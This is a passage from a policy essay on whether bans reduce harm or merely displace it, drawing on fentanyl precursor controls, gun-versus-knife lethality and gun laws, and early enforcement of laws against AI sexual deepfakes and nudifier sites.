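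Drug users also noticed the change. Vangelov and Reuter, in *Has there been an interruption in fentanyl supply?*, searched a Reddit fentanyl forum for the word "drought". It appeared in 18 of 13,682 threads (about 0.13 percent) between January 2020 and June 2023, and in 143 of 3,993 threads (about 3.6 percent) between July 2023 and October 2024.

The link to China is inferred from a comparison with Canada. Mexican groups make most of the fentanyl that Americans use, while Canadian groups make much of what Canadians use, but both depend on chemicals from China. Deaths began to fall in the United States and Canada around the same time. Trouble among Mexican cartels or at the US border would not explain the fall in Canada. Jonathan Caulkins, who co-wrote the study, told the Washington Examiner that "something happened in China, whether it was official action or otherwise".

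Deaths began to fall in mid-2023, before Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that November to cooperate on drugs. Chinese authorities then removed online advertisements for precursors, closed some marketplaces and warned chemical companies. By Liu's account, China added seven chemicals to its list of controlled precursors in September 2024 and two more in July 2025. These steps could have prolonged a shortage but could not have started it. Suppliers may have become cautious earlier for some other reason.

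Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026), in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, made the most detailed objection. They reasoned that if falling purity reduces deaths, rising purity should increase them, and they looked at the four regions of the United States separately. Between July 2022 and September 2023, reported purity doubled from 12.8 to 25.8 percent, but the monthly rate of fentanyl deaths fell by 45 percent in the Midwest, 20 percent in the Northeast and 15 percent in the South, and rose only in the West, by 9 percent. In the following year, purity fell by more than half, and deaths fell by 44 to 49 percent in all four regions.

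Deaths and purity therefore moved together mainly while both were falling, when many other things were also returning to normal after the pandemic. To show how misleading this can be, Dasgupta and colleagues compared overdose deaths with inflation, which cannot plausibly cause or prevent an overdose. They found a correlation of 0.63, where 1 would mean that the two moved in perfect step. That is higher than the 0.37 that Vangelov and colleagues had reported between deaths and purity.

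Dasgupta and colleagues also distrust the purity figures. In 2023 the DEA told its laboratories to concentrate on seizures of more than 800 grams, which are usually purer than what people buy on the street. Some of the rise and fall in purity may therefore reflect which seizures the chemists tested. But this also weakens the objection, because if the national figures are a poor measure of street drugs, their failure to match regional deaths is weak evidence about whether a shortage occurred. The forum posts and the number of seizures do not depend on purity, though fewer seizures could also mean less police work, and people who post on Reddit are not typical drug users.

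Several other explanations compete with a shortage caused by China:

- Fewer people may be at risk. *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* cites a fall in the number of Americans with opioid use disorder from 2.1 million in 2016 to 1.6 million in 2019, and a model published before the decline that predicted a peak in 2023. Peter Reuter, one of the authors of the *Science* paper, told EMS1 that a drop in demand should have lowered prices, and that prices had not gone down.
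- The pandemic may have hastened the deaths of the people most at risk, leaving fewer of them afterwards. The Cato Institute reports this suggestion by Burke and Jalal, who don't rule out a supply shock but regard it as part of a longer story.
- Police may have caused a shortage in Mexico. Austin, Timbs and Potter (2026), in *Triangulating Friction Points in the Fentanyl Supply Chain*, used shipping records, seizures and deaths to locate the disruption, and they attribute a substantial part of the decline to operations against the cartels.
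- Wider access to naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, and to treatment probably saved lives too, as did users who took smaller doses or stopped injecting.

Liu calls the supply shock "a plausible explanation, not a settled causal finding", and the evidence does not support a stronger claim. A shortage of some size probably occurred, but nobody knows how much of the fall in deaths it explains. If the shortage was large, it is the most important exception to the third premise in drug control. Producers could in principle buy chemicals in India or use other production methods, and the Partnership to End Addiction notes that the researchers cannot explain why the effect has not worn off.

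### New compounds and new source countries

Chemists can often alter a banned drug slightly to make a similar one that the law does not name. In 2017 China banned carfentanil, a relative of fentanyl. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* recounts that US overdose deaths dipped in 2018 and rose again in 2019. In 2019 China banned the whole class of fentanyl-related substances, so small changes to the molecule no longer got around the law.

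Suppliers responded by selling ingredients. Liu describes how the main risk from China moved from finished fentanyl to precursors, which Mexican groups turned into the drug. US overdose deaths from all drugs reached 106,699 in 2021 and 107,941 in 2022. The class ban had closed one route without reducing the harm, and later controls targeted the precursors. Producers can also move a step further back in the supply chain by using "designer precursors", which Giommoni and colleagues describe as chemicals invented to get around the controls, often with no legitimate use.

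The drugs replacing fentanyl differ by market. According to Petrova, Canadian laboratories found dealers replacing it with close chemical relatives. In Philadelphia, a cluster of overdoses days after the *Science* paper appeared caused no deaths, and PhillyVoice reported that samples of the drugs involved contained little or no fentanyl. Filter mentions medetomidine, a sedative that makes overdoses harder to treat. The Cato Institute points to nitazenes, a separate family of potent synthetic opioids that increasingly appear in toxicology reports. Producers make them from different ingredients, so controls on fentanyl precursors do not stop them.

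Whether this leaves drug users better off depends on the relative harm of the substitute. Dasgupta and colleagues report that some users of fentanyl mixed with xylazine, another sedative, dislike the mixture and take less of it or use it less often. Overdoses of the mixture also appear to be less severe. The relative harm of this substitute may therefore be below one for deaths, though sedatives cause injuries and medical problems of their own. Nitazenes could easily be as deadly as fentanyl.

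Australia had a comparable experience when heroin suddenly became scarce around 2000, and opioid overdose deaths fell by 60 percent. Methamphetamine use increased soon afterwards, but Reuter told Filter that a fair reading of the research, at least until a few years ago, would still show substantial benefits. Researchers disagree about what caused the shortage. Dobkin and colleagues attribute it to the Taliban's suppression of opium poppies, while The New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War* credits law enforcement and the country's geography.

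### When replacement was slow

In the formula from the first section, f is the share of searchers who find a substitute. The drug evidence suggests that f starts low after a control and climbs as producers adapt. If it rose steadily from zero to one over 18 months, the control would prevent nine months' worth of the harm the searchers would otherwise have done, and none after the 18 months. The benefit of a control therefore depends on how fast f climbs, and in drug markets that speed depended on a few conditions.

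Replacement took longer when few companies supplied the missing ingredient. In 2007 Mexico closed a company that it accused of illegally importing pseudoephedrine. Treatment admissions for methamphetamine then fell by 56 percent in Mexico and 48 percent in Texas. Mexico's near-total ban on the chemical a year later had no measurable effect in the United States, perhaps because the closure had already removed most of the supply that the ban could have stopped.

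It also mattered whether producers had another method, as methamphetamine producers did. When Mexico restricted pseudoephedrine imports in 2005, they switched to a process that does not need it. The new process at first made a weaker form of the drug, so the relative harm was below one for a time. Cocaine and heroin producers have fewer alternative chemicals and cannot easily move, which Giommoni and colleagues think explains why shortages of those drugs lasted longer. Dobkin and Nicosia had expected cocaine and heroin to be harder to disrupt than methamphetamine. Many farmers grow the plants, but the chemicals needed to process them may come from far fewer places.

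The longest-lasting effect in the review came from controlling a substitute chemical. Cocaine producers need potassium permanganate, which the United States had controlled since 1989. In the early 2000s, American production and exports of sodium permanganate, which does the same job, surged. The United States extended its controls to sodium permanganate in 2006, and cocaine use fell for years afterward.

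Controls also stayed effective for longer when no neighbouring country supplied the same chemical or the finished drug. Mexican imports undid much of the effect of the American rules, and the Czech rules failed because neighbouring countries had not adopted them. A government that acts alone can therefore expect a shorter delay than several governments that act together.

Finally, Reuter and Caulkins suggest that a shortage may hurt new users more than heavy users, because new users know fewer sellers and care more about the price. Heavy users are more likely to know someone who still has a supply. Casual misusers are the AI equivalent of new users.

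## Firearms: whether the substitute does as much harm

The last premise of the displacement argument is that the substitute does as much harm as the banned means. Researchers have tested this premise most thoroughly on guns and knives. Almost anyone who loses access to a gun can find a knife, and police record the deaths from both.

### Guns and knives in Chicago

In 1958 the criminologist Marvin Wolfgang, who had studied homicides in Philadelphia, argued that taking guns away would prevent few killings because the attackers would use another weapon. Ten years later the law professor Franklin Zimring, in *Is Gun Control Likely To Reduce Violent Killings?*, tested this claim on three years of Chicago police records.

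| Weapon, 1965–67 | Attacks the victim survived | Killings | Deaths per 100 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | 5,583 | 777 | 12.2 |
| Knives | 16,127 | 391 | 2.4 |

A gun attack was about five times as likely to kill as a knife attack, so relative harm, measured in deaths, was about 0.2. Even if all 6,360 gun attackers had switched to knives, and their attacks had killed at the usual rate for knives, deaths among their victims would have fallen by about four fifths, from 777 to about 150.

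Zimring refused to make that prediction, because it would mean assuming that people who used guns were no more intent on killing than people who used knives. But he argued that most killers in Chicago had no fixed plan to kill. In 1967, 82 percent of homicides grew out of quarrels, and in more than half of them the attacker, the victim or both had been drinking. Only 30 percent of the people who died of gunshots had more than one wound, although most guns hold several bullets. In such cases the fight ends when one person is hurt, and the weapon largely determines whether the injury is fatal.

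More recent American figures show the same imbalance. According to *Firearms and Violence*, offenders use guns in 28 percent of serious violent crimes but in 71.5 percent of homicides. This implies that a violent crime with a gun is about six and a half times as likely to end in death as one without. That ratio overstates how much deadlier guns are than knives, since many of the crimes without guns involve only fists.

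### Whether determined attackers choose guns

Skeptics reply that someone who badly wants to kill will get a gun, while someone who wants to frighten or hurt may grab a kitchen knife. If so, part of the difference in death rates comes from intent, and determined attackers would still kill more often after switching to another weapon.

Zimring used the location and number of wounds as evidence of intent. Over four weeks in late 1967, 70% of knife attacks caused a wound to the chest, abdomen, head, neck, back or shoulders, compared with 56% of gun attacks. Knife attackers were also more likely to wound the victim several times. By these measures they were at least as serious as gun attackers. He then made the assumptions least favourable to his case, counting every gun attack as serious but only those knife attacks that left a puncture wound in a vital area. Guns were still two and a half times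 as deadly, which puts the relative harm of knives at 0.4.

A small group of killers determined enough to kill with any weapon would also raise the relative harm. If they made up 30 percent of gun killers, and the rest would have killed a fifth as often with a knife, 44 of every 100 gun deaths would still happen (30 plus 14 of the other 70), for a relative harm of 0.44. Even then, a complete switch to knives would prevent more than half of the deaths.

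However, wounds are an imperfect guide to an attacker's intent. A better test compares attackers who all chose guns. Zimring did this in 1972 by comparing guns of different types, and found that those firing larger bullets killed more often (The Regulatory Review, *Guns Do Kill People*, 2018). Braga and Cook repeated the test in *The Association of Firearm Caliber With Likelihood of Death From Gunshot Injury* (2018), using five years of Boston police investigation files. The odds that the victim would die were 2.25 times as high with a medium-calibre gun as with a small-calibre one, and 4.5 times as high with a large-calibre one. Calibre was not significantly linked to the circumstances of the attack or to signs that the shooter was determined to kill.

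Braga and Cook calculated that if every shooter had used a small-calibre gun, gun homicides would have fallen by about 40 percent, which implies a relative harm of 0.6. The data come from one city, and police files don't fully record shooters' intentions. Still, the result is hard to explain by intent alone, since most shooters probably use whichever gun they have.

A robber who switches from a gun to a knife might kill fewer people but injure more. Kleck and McElrath found in 1991 that an aggressor with a gun was less likely to attack and injure the victim, perhaps because people seldom resist a gun. But Wells and Horney later interviewed prisoners about violent incidents in their past and found that having a gun or knife made an attack more likely. The evidence on deaths is much more consistent than the evidence on injuries.

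### Rules about buyers

Studies of gun laws offer a second test of the premise. If people denied a gun kill by other means, a law that reduces gun homicides should increase other homicides by the same number and leave the total unchanged. *What Are the Most Effective Policies in Reducing Gun Homicides?* (Siegel and Boine, 2019) therefore examines total, gun and non-gun homicide rates separately. Its priorities include background checks on all gun sales and a ban on gun possession by people with a record of violence.

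The research organization RAND has spent a decade grading such studies. The fifth and final edition of its review, *The Science of Gun Policy* (RAND, 2026), draws on 207 studies and rates the evidence for an effect as "limited", "moderate" or "supportive", from weakest to strongest. The grades measure how much good research finds an effect in the same direction, so a law with a moderate grade does not necessarily save more lives than one with a limited grade. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) summarizes many of the grades.

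| Law | Grade and finding |
|---|---|
| Background checks at licensed dealers | Moderate: fewer gun homicides |
| Background checks on private sales too | Moderate: fewer homicides in total |
| Permit required before purchase | Limited: fewer gun homicides and fewer in total |
| Waiting period before the buyer gets the gun | Moderate: fewer homicides in total |
| No guns for people under a domestic violence restraining order | Moderate: fewer killings of partners, with guns and in total |
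| Ban on assault weapons | Inconclusive for homicides and mass shootings |
| Ban on high-capacity magazines | Inconclusive for homicides; limited: fewer mass shootings |

The findings on total homicides count against the fourth premise. People under restraining orders have a particular victim in mind and have kitchen knives at home, yet when the law takes away their guns, fewer partners die. The evidence is stronger for laws that require people to hand over the guns they already own than for laws that only forbid possession.

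The Brady Act, which took effect in February 1994, required licensed dealers nationwide to check whether a handgun buyer had a criminal record or another disqualification. Eighteen states and Washington, D.C., already had similar rules, so Ludwig and Cook (*JAMA*, 2000) used them as a control group for the 32 states where the rules were new. Homicide rates in the two groups did not differ significantly after the law. The only clear difference was a fall in gun suicides among people aged 55 and over.

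One likely reason is that the act covered only licensed dealers, so private owners could still sell guns without a check. In a 2016 survey by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, about 10 percent of prisoners who had a gun during their offence had obtained it from a shop or other retail source, and 43 percent had obtained it on the street or from the underground market. Dealer checks do not directly block people who buy on the street or underground. The act may also have made it harder to smuggle guns into the states that already had checks, which served as the control group. If so, homicide rates there would have fallen too, and the comparison would have missed that benefit. RAND's moderate grade for dealer checks rests on more research than this one study.

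Permit laws cover more of the market. Buyers must first apply for a permit from the police or another authority, often in person and with fingerprints, and in many states must also show it to private sellers. Siegel compared 12 states that introduced universal background checks without permits with seven that introduced permits, using data from 1976 to 2022. According to TheGunMag, a gun-rights magazine, gun homicide rates changed only slightly in the states without permits and fell by between 2 and 32 percent in those with them. Permits may work better because they leave fewer other ways to get a gun, but states that adopt them may differ in other respects, and RAND rates the evidence as limited.

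### Rules about particular models

From September 1994 to September 2004, the United States banned the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic guns, known as assault weapons, and of magazines holding more than 10 rounds. The ban exempted magazines that people already lawfully owned, according to *Assault Weapons and High-Capacity Magazines* by Everytown, a group that campaigns for gun control. The law defined many of the banned guns by features such as bayonet mounts and flash suppressors, so manufacturers could sell nearly the same rifle without those features.

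Christopher Koper's 2004 evaluation for the Justice Department found the displacement that critics of bans predict. The share of gun crimes involving assault weapons fell by 17 to 72 percent in the cities he studied. Through at least the late 1990s, however, the use of other guns with large magazines offset this decline, because millions of the old magazines were still for sale. In most shootings, these guns were as deadly as the banned models, so the relative harm of the substitutes was close to one.

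The ban could not have prevented many deaths in any case. Koper estimated that assault weapons accounted for only 2 to 8 percent of gun crimes before 1994, so even if every one of those criminals had given up, gun crime would have fallen by about 8 percent at most. The National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, makes the same point in *Virginia Legislature Moves Semi-Auto and Magazine Ban* (2026). Citing five years of FBI figures, it writes that killers used knives more than three times as often as rifles of any kind. It also quotes Koper's prediction that the effects of renewing the ban would probably be "small at best".

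Mass shootings could be different, because large magazines most help an attacker who fires many shots at a crowd. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that the federal ban prevented about five public mass shootings in ten years. With so few events, the estimate depends heavily on the trend that researchers assume would have occurred without the ban. UConn ARMS's *Renewing Assault Weapons Ban Could Have Prevented Mass Shootings* reports that renewing the ban would have prevented many more between 2005 and 2022. RAND calls the evidence on assault weapon bans inconclusive.

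NRA-ILA quotes the criminologist James Alan Fox, who wrote of mass killers that "to them, the will to kill cannot be denied." He may well be right that they will find another weapon, but that doesn't settle how many people they would kill with it. An attacker who has to reload every 10 rounds gives people more chances to run. *New Report*, from the Everytown for Gun Safety Support Fund's project The Smoking Gun, points out that all ten of the deadliest and most injurious US mass shootings since 2016 involved both an assault weapon and a high-capacity magazine. But attackers who want many victims would naturally choose that equipment, so the comparison has the same weakness as the one between guns and knives.

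Bans on particular gun models also leave existing guns in circulation. Americans own between 265 and 393 million guns, according to RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023). A ban on an open-weight AI model would have a similar problem, since people could download the model before the ban took effect and copy it for free afterwards.

### Guns from other states and other sources

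American police can ask the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) to trace a recovered gun to the shop that first sold it. The results show where criminals' guns come from after a state tightens its rules.

In July 1993 Virginia limited buyers to one handgun a month, because traffickers had been buying handguns in bulk there and selling them in northern cities. Weil and Knox examined guns that southeastern dealers had sold and police had recovered in the Northeast. Virginia dealers had sold about 35 percent of those bought before the law and about 16 percent of those bought after it.

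Cook and Braga found a similar change in Chicago after the Brady Act. Fewer of the city's crime guns came from states where the Act had introduced background checks, which supports the suspicion that Ludwig and Cook's control states also benefited. Yet the share of Chicago's homicides committed with guns did not fall, so traffickers may have replaced the lost supply with guns bought in Illinois.

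Webster, Vernick and Hepburn traced crime guns in 25 American cities. In cities whose states required both a licence to buy a gun and registration of the gun, about 34 percent of traced guns came from shops in the same state. Where states required neither, the figure was about 84 percent. This looks like displacement across state lines, but the percentages alone cannot prove it. Suppose a city has 1,000 crime guns, 840 from in-state shops and 160 from other states. If strict laws cut the in-state supply to 82 and nothing replaces the missing guns, the in-state share is 34 percent and the city has 242 crime guns. If traffickers replace every missing gun, the in-state share could also be 34 percent, with 340 in-state guns and 660 imported ones. Telling the two cases apart requires data on the total number of guns, their street price or the number of shootings. The homicide evidence on permits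 suggests that the replacement is incomplete.

Some buyers now avoid dealers by making a gun at home. They finish a partly made frame from a kit, or print one on a 3D printer, and add ordinary metal parts. These guns have no serial number, so police cannot trace them to a buyer. Everytown warns that they let minors and people with a history of violence get around gun laws entirely. American police reported 1,629 suspected privately made guns to the ATF in 2017 and 27,490 in 2023. Part of this almost seventeenfold increase comes from police learning to recognize and report the guns, but the increase is too large to dismiss.

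A finished homemade pistol can be about as deadly as one from a shop. The main protection is the effort it takes to make one, and kits reduce that effort. In 2022 the ATF began treating the most complete kits as guns, requiring sellers to add serial numbers and run background checks on buyers. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in March 2025. The rule does little to stop someone from printing the frame from a downloaded file.

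### What transfers to AI

The gun evidence suggests that the harm remaining after displacement depends mainly on how closely the nearest substitute matches what the ban removed. A knife is a poor substitute for a gun, so laws that keep people from having any gun can save lives even if many of those people attack anyway. The 1994 assault weapons ban had little measurable effect on homicide, and a slightly different rifle with a magazine made before the ban was nearly as good as a banned one. By the same reasoning, closing one nudifier app achieves far less than removing all of them.

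In AI research, the closest measure to Zimring's ratio is uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with an AI system than with the best alternative. If a system lets an attacker do five times as much harm as the alternative, an attacker who loses access to it can still do a fifth as much harm. The harm falls much less if the attacker can switch to another AI system of similar ability.

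The ratio also changes as technology does. The Council on Criminal Justice reports that violent incidents with guns were five times as likely to end in a killing in 2020 as in 1994, while the figure for incidents without guns rose 2.7 times. The substitute's relative harm therefore fell by almost half. Vital City's *Before the Trigger Is Pulled* attributes part of the more recent rise in deaths from shootings to large magazines and to small devices that turn a pistol into an automatic weapon. With AI, the ratio could move in the other direction. As open-weight models approach the ability of commercial ones, it rises towards one, and a ban that worked well at first may become much less effective within a few years.

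People who switch may also differ from people who give up. Leaving that aside, suppose a company that sells cloned voices bans 100 fraudsters, who had each been taking the same amount of money from victims. Ten give up, so d is 0.1 in the net-effect formula, 1 − (1 − d) × h. If the other 90 go back to telephoning in their own voices and take a fifth as much, h is 0.2 and the ban prevents 82 percent of the losses. If they instead install an open-weight voice model that works nearly as well, and h is 0.9, the ban prevents only 19 percent.

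If the ten who gave up were beginners who had been taking only 2 percent of the money, d must be 0.02 to measure losses. The ban still prevents about 80 percent of the losses when the substitute is poor, but only about 12 percent when it is good. Who gives up therefore matters little when the substitute is much worse, but a great deal when it is nearly as good.

The most determined offenders may also find better substitutes than others do. Zimring conceded that a ban on guns would do little about gangland assassins, who would turn to weapons such as dynamite. A bomb can kill more people than a pistol, so a committed attacker's substitute may do more harm than the gun would have (a relative harm above one), even where the average for all attackers is 0.2.

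## Bans on AI uses so far: sexual deepfakes and closed accounts

Most laws against particular uses of AI concern sexual deepfakes, which are realistic sexual images, videos or audio of real people who did not agree to them. AI providers ban a wider range of misuse, including fraud and political propaganda, and enforce their bans by closing accounts. The evidence on both kinds of ban is thinner than on gun or drug bans, because they are new and nobody counts the offences as reliably as police count homicides.

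### Whom each law threatens

*Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, compares the offences in more than a dozen jurisdictions. The four sets of rules below set penalties for quite different people.

| Law | Who has to fear it | What it forbids | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, since 2 December 2026 | Suppliers and professional users | Supplying or using AI systems to make such images | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
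| England and Wales, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Users | Making an intimate image of someone without consent, or asking for one | Whatever a magistrates' court can impose |
| South Korea | Users and viewers | Making, possessing, buying, saving or watching such images | 7 years in prison for making, 3 years for the rest |
| United States, TAKE IT DOWN Act | People who publish, and platforms | Publishing such images or threatening to; platforms must remove them within 48 hours | 2 years in prison for publishing |

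A pupil who puts a classmate's yearbook photograph through a nudifier commits a crime in South Korea and in England and Wales, even if nobody else sees the result. US federal law applies only if the pupil publishes the image or threatens to, although Florida and Texas also punish making it. The EU ban does not cover the pupil, because the AI Act's rules for users exclude personal, non-professional activity. National law may still apply. The Netherlands, for example, punishes making such an image with up to a year in prison, and a separate EU directive requires every member state to make sharing such images a crime by June 2027.

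Several countries now base the sexual deepfake offence on lack of consent alone, so prosecutors need not prove why the offender made the image. This makes a conviction more likely after an arrest but does nothing about images the victim never discovers.

The EU ban applies mainly to suppliers. Parliament and the member states added it to the AI Act in July 2026, after users of the chatbot Grok produced large numbers of sexual images of women and children. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) forbids supplying a system whose purpose is to make such images. It also forbids supplying a general system if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without significant technical changes and the supplier has not taken "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent this. These measures could include cleaning the training data, training the model to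 refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. They count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

This standard combines a ban with an access control. A general image service can stay on the market if its safeguards work, and the fine gives its owner a reason to build them. A service meant for intimate images must have a reliable way to obtain and prove the depicted person's consent. For open-weight models, the corrections the law expects depend on how the supplier released the system. According to *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026), a person who strips the safeguards out of an open model becomes responsible for the altered version as if it were a new product. That person may be anonymous and is often much harder to find than the company that made the model.

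### South Korea: more reports or more offences?

South Korea is a good place to look for deterrence because its penalties are severe and its police publish detailed figures. In August 2024 the public learned of Telegram chat rooms where members shared faked sexual images of people they knew. On 28 August police began a crackdown, and in late September the National Assembly made it a crime to possess or watch such images and raised the maximum sentence for making them from five years to seven.

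| Period | Sexual deepfake cases reported per day |
|---|---|
| 2024, before the crackdown | 1.85 |
| 28 August to 25 September 2024 | 12.66 |
| Peak week, 7 to 13 September 2024 | 17.57 |
| 18 to 25 October 2024 | 2.86 |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | about 4.3 |

The 2024 figures come from Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Reported at an Average of 12.66 Cases per Day* and The Korea Times (2024). The last figure is the 1,553 cases in The Star's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (2025) averaged over a year, and police may have counted those cases slightly differently.

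Korean police credited arrests with the slowdown in autumn 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *Police Arrest 506 Deepfake Sexual Crime Suspects and Detain 23 This Year*. But the number of reports depends on both how many offences take place and how many victims come forward. Suppose offenders commit ten offences a day throughout, and victims at first report two of them. A crackdown persuades victims to report four in ten, and 300 victims of older offences also come forward in the first month. Reports jump from 2 a day to 14, then drop to 4 when the older cases run out, although offending never changed. The Korean figures look much like this. They don't rule out deterrence, but anyone who looked only at the fall from 17.57 to 2.86 reports a day would probably overestimate it.

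The chance of punishment rose. *Police crack down on teen deepfake crimes* reports that police arrested 963 suspects in the first seven months of the crackdown, or about 138 a month, compared with 267 from January to August 2024, or about 33 a month. From November 2024 to October 2025, police solved 3,411 of 4,413 reported online sexual offences of all kinds, or 77 percent, according to The Korea Herald. Many offenders fake images of people they know, which narrows the search for a suspect more than is usual in fraud cases. Enforcement may be weakest where it depends on victims to report offences. If victims report one offence in five, solving 77 percent of reported cases gives an offender only a 15 percent chance of getting caught.

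Later figures show no clear sign of the fall in offending that research on the certainty of being caught would predict from such a rise in arrests. In the next crackdown, from 17 November 2025 to 31 October 2026, police made arrests in 3,267 online sexual offence cases, according to Edaily's *아동성착취물 2000개 가지고 있던 20대男 검거* (2026). That was 4 percent fewer than a year earlier, but the period was about two weeks shorter, and the daily rate was just over nine cases in both periods. These totals cover all online sexual offences and depend on police effort as well as on crime, so sexual deepfake offences could have risen or fallen within them.

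By August 2026 South Korea's media regulator had more than 17,000 sexual deepfake videos up for review, already more than in all of 2025 (The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026)). The increase is bad for victims, but the number of videos is a poor measure of deterrence because one person can make hundreds of images. In September 2026 police arrested a serving officer in Seoul who had allegedly made more than 400 sexual deepfakes of people he knew over more than two years, as Jung (2026) reports in *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes*. If better tools let each offender make twice as many videos, the total would rise even if a third of offenders stopped.

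The ages of the suspects are slightly more encouraging, because the share who were teenagers fell after late 2024. Teenagers made up 74 percent of the suspects whom police booked for sexual deepfakes in the first seven months of 2024 (OPB's *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes*, 2024) and 81 percent of those arrested by late October. Of the 963 people arrested up to March 2025, 669 were teenagers, or 69 percent (Asia Business Daily's *Police Arrest 963 for Deepfake Sexual Crimes*). Over the year to October 2025 the share was nearly 62 percent. Teenagers may have been deterred when police arrested their classmates, which would fit the idea that casual misusers are the easiest to deter. Or police may have started with the easy cases in schools and reached more adults later. Some of the youngest offenders don't face a criminal sentence at all, since 78 of the 506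 people arrested by October 2024 were too young for criminal punishment.

The first premise therefore remains plausible but unproven in South Korea. Heavy penalties and many arrests have not visibly reduced sexual deepfakes there, but the tools became cheaper and better in the same years, and offending might have grown faster without the law. Figures from England and Wales will be just as hard to interpret. Making a sexual deepfake of an adult without sharing it was not a crime there before the 2025 act, so recorded offences will rise from zero even if the law deters many people.

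### What happened when sites closed

The largest sexual deepfake site, MrDeepFakes, closed in May 2025, just after Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. According to its closing notice, the site shut down because it had lost data and a service provider had cut it off. To find out where activity went, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied three other forums that had separate sections for sexual deepfakes and other pornography. They used the other pornography sections as a control, since the law and the closure should have affected them much less.

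Sharing of sexual deepfakes and requests for them both increased on the three forums relative to the control sections, and some of the forums gained new contributors. Evidently some users looked for another site and found one, as the second and third premises predict. Total harm may still have fallen. If the closed site had carried 1,000 posts a week and the three forums together gained 300, only 30 percent of the closed site's activity would have moved to them, and the other 700 posts would have disappeared unless Telegram groups or other sites took them up. The same image may also do less harm on a forum with a smaller audience. Because the law and the closure came within weeks of each other, their effects cannot be separated in this study.

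Authorities have since closed more sites themselves. The US Justice Department seized several in June 2026 (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). In September the Manhattan district attorney seized 12 domains that had used the faces and bodies of some 1,200 people (Manhattan District Attorney's Office, *Manhattan D.A.'s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). The prosecutor declined to say whether arrests would follow (Greig, *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites*, 2026). In October American and French authorities seized two more sites and arrested a 25-year-old Frenchman suspected of running them (CyberScoop, *FBI, French authorities seize deepfake CSAM-for-sale websites*, 2026). The arrest may matter more than the seizures, since many booter sites came back after police took their domains.

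An audit published in October 2026 offers a way to measure what such closures achieve. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They connected 50 members with sexual deepfakes. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. Eight women appeared in manipulated images that were still online. The audit also found "gateway" pages for 22 members, which put a politician's portrait or biography next to a link to a nudifier.

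For ten members, Google still listed pages on the site CFAKE almost four months after authorities had seized it. The links no longer lead to an image, but they still place a politician's name next to a pornographic site. Shultz and colleagues conclude that existing bans have trouble deterring the crime because offenders are hard to identify and victims have to find and report the images themselves. They also see early hints that the trade is going underground. Their audit covers a single week, so it cannot show whether exposure was rising or falling.

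### The first days of the EU ban

On the morning the EU ban took effect, nine of the ten most-visited nudifier websites were still available in Germany and Italy. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reports that the ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. Most of the sites appeared to rely on users ticking a box to confirm they had consent.

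Mantzarlis and a co-author tested ten sites with a photorealistic picture of someone who does not exist, to avoid undressing a real person. No site rejected the picture because of its content, eight began to undress the figure without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The law protects only identifiable people, so a site does not break it by accepting such a picture. An inspector would need photographs of real volunteers to prove a violation, and Mantzarlis proposes that regulators create a legal way to run such tests.

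The only site that seemed to have gone offline operated under Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). One case proves little, but it fits the booter figures, where police action had the most effect in countries that cooperate with each other. If a seller earned a million euros a year from a nudifier and had enough money to pay the maximum fine of 35 million, a yearly chance of about 3 percent of having to pay it would make the business unprofitable on average. For an anonymous owner outside the EU, the chance of having to pay may be close to zero.

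A user of the Estonian site can switch to any of nine others and do about as much harm, so the relative harm of switching is about one. New sellers do not need to develop anything difficult. At least two of the sites that Mantzarlis examined send customers' photographs to what the sites call Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

The firms between sellers and users are easier to reach than the sellers. The European Commission has sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about nudifiers on their services. A Dutch study by Offlimits (2025), an organization that works against online abuse, suggests that such firms can limit access. It found no apps made specifically for faking nudes in the Apple and Google stores, though a Google search led directly to lists of nudifier websites. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, however,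 reports that these tools often have apps in the stores. The two may have counted differently, since a seller can present a nudifier as an ordinary photo editor.

Enforcement is uneven so far. National authorities have to apply the ban, and the Commission's AI Office coordinates them. Germany's network regulator has received more than 40 new posts for its AI work, as Köver reports, while Austria had not yet named an authority when the ban began, according to the Austrian Green party (Grüne, 2026). Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member of the European Parliament and a target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". The short-lived effect of the drunk-driving campaigns supports the comparison.

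Italy had tried a narrower measure a year earlier. In October 2025 its data protection authority barred the nudifier Clothoff from processing Italian users' personal data, according to MLex's *Clothoff fake nudity AI tool banned from using Italian users' personal data* (2025). The order left other nudifiers available, so even if Clothoff had fully complied, its users would probably have switched to another.

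### Closed accounts

A provider's rules can reach people whom no court can, if the company enforces them. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and small apps that run them, forbids sexual images made without consent. But the research group AI Forensics found that only 3 percent of the apps it audited there checked their own output, The Next Web reports, and the group's lead researcher said users were making such images with the apps. The Next Web also notes that if regulators ban one app, the underlying model stays available for other apps.

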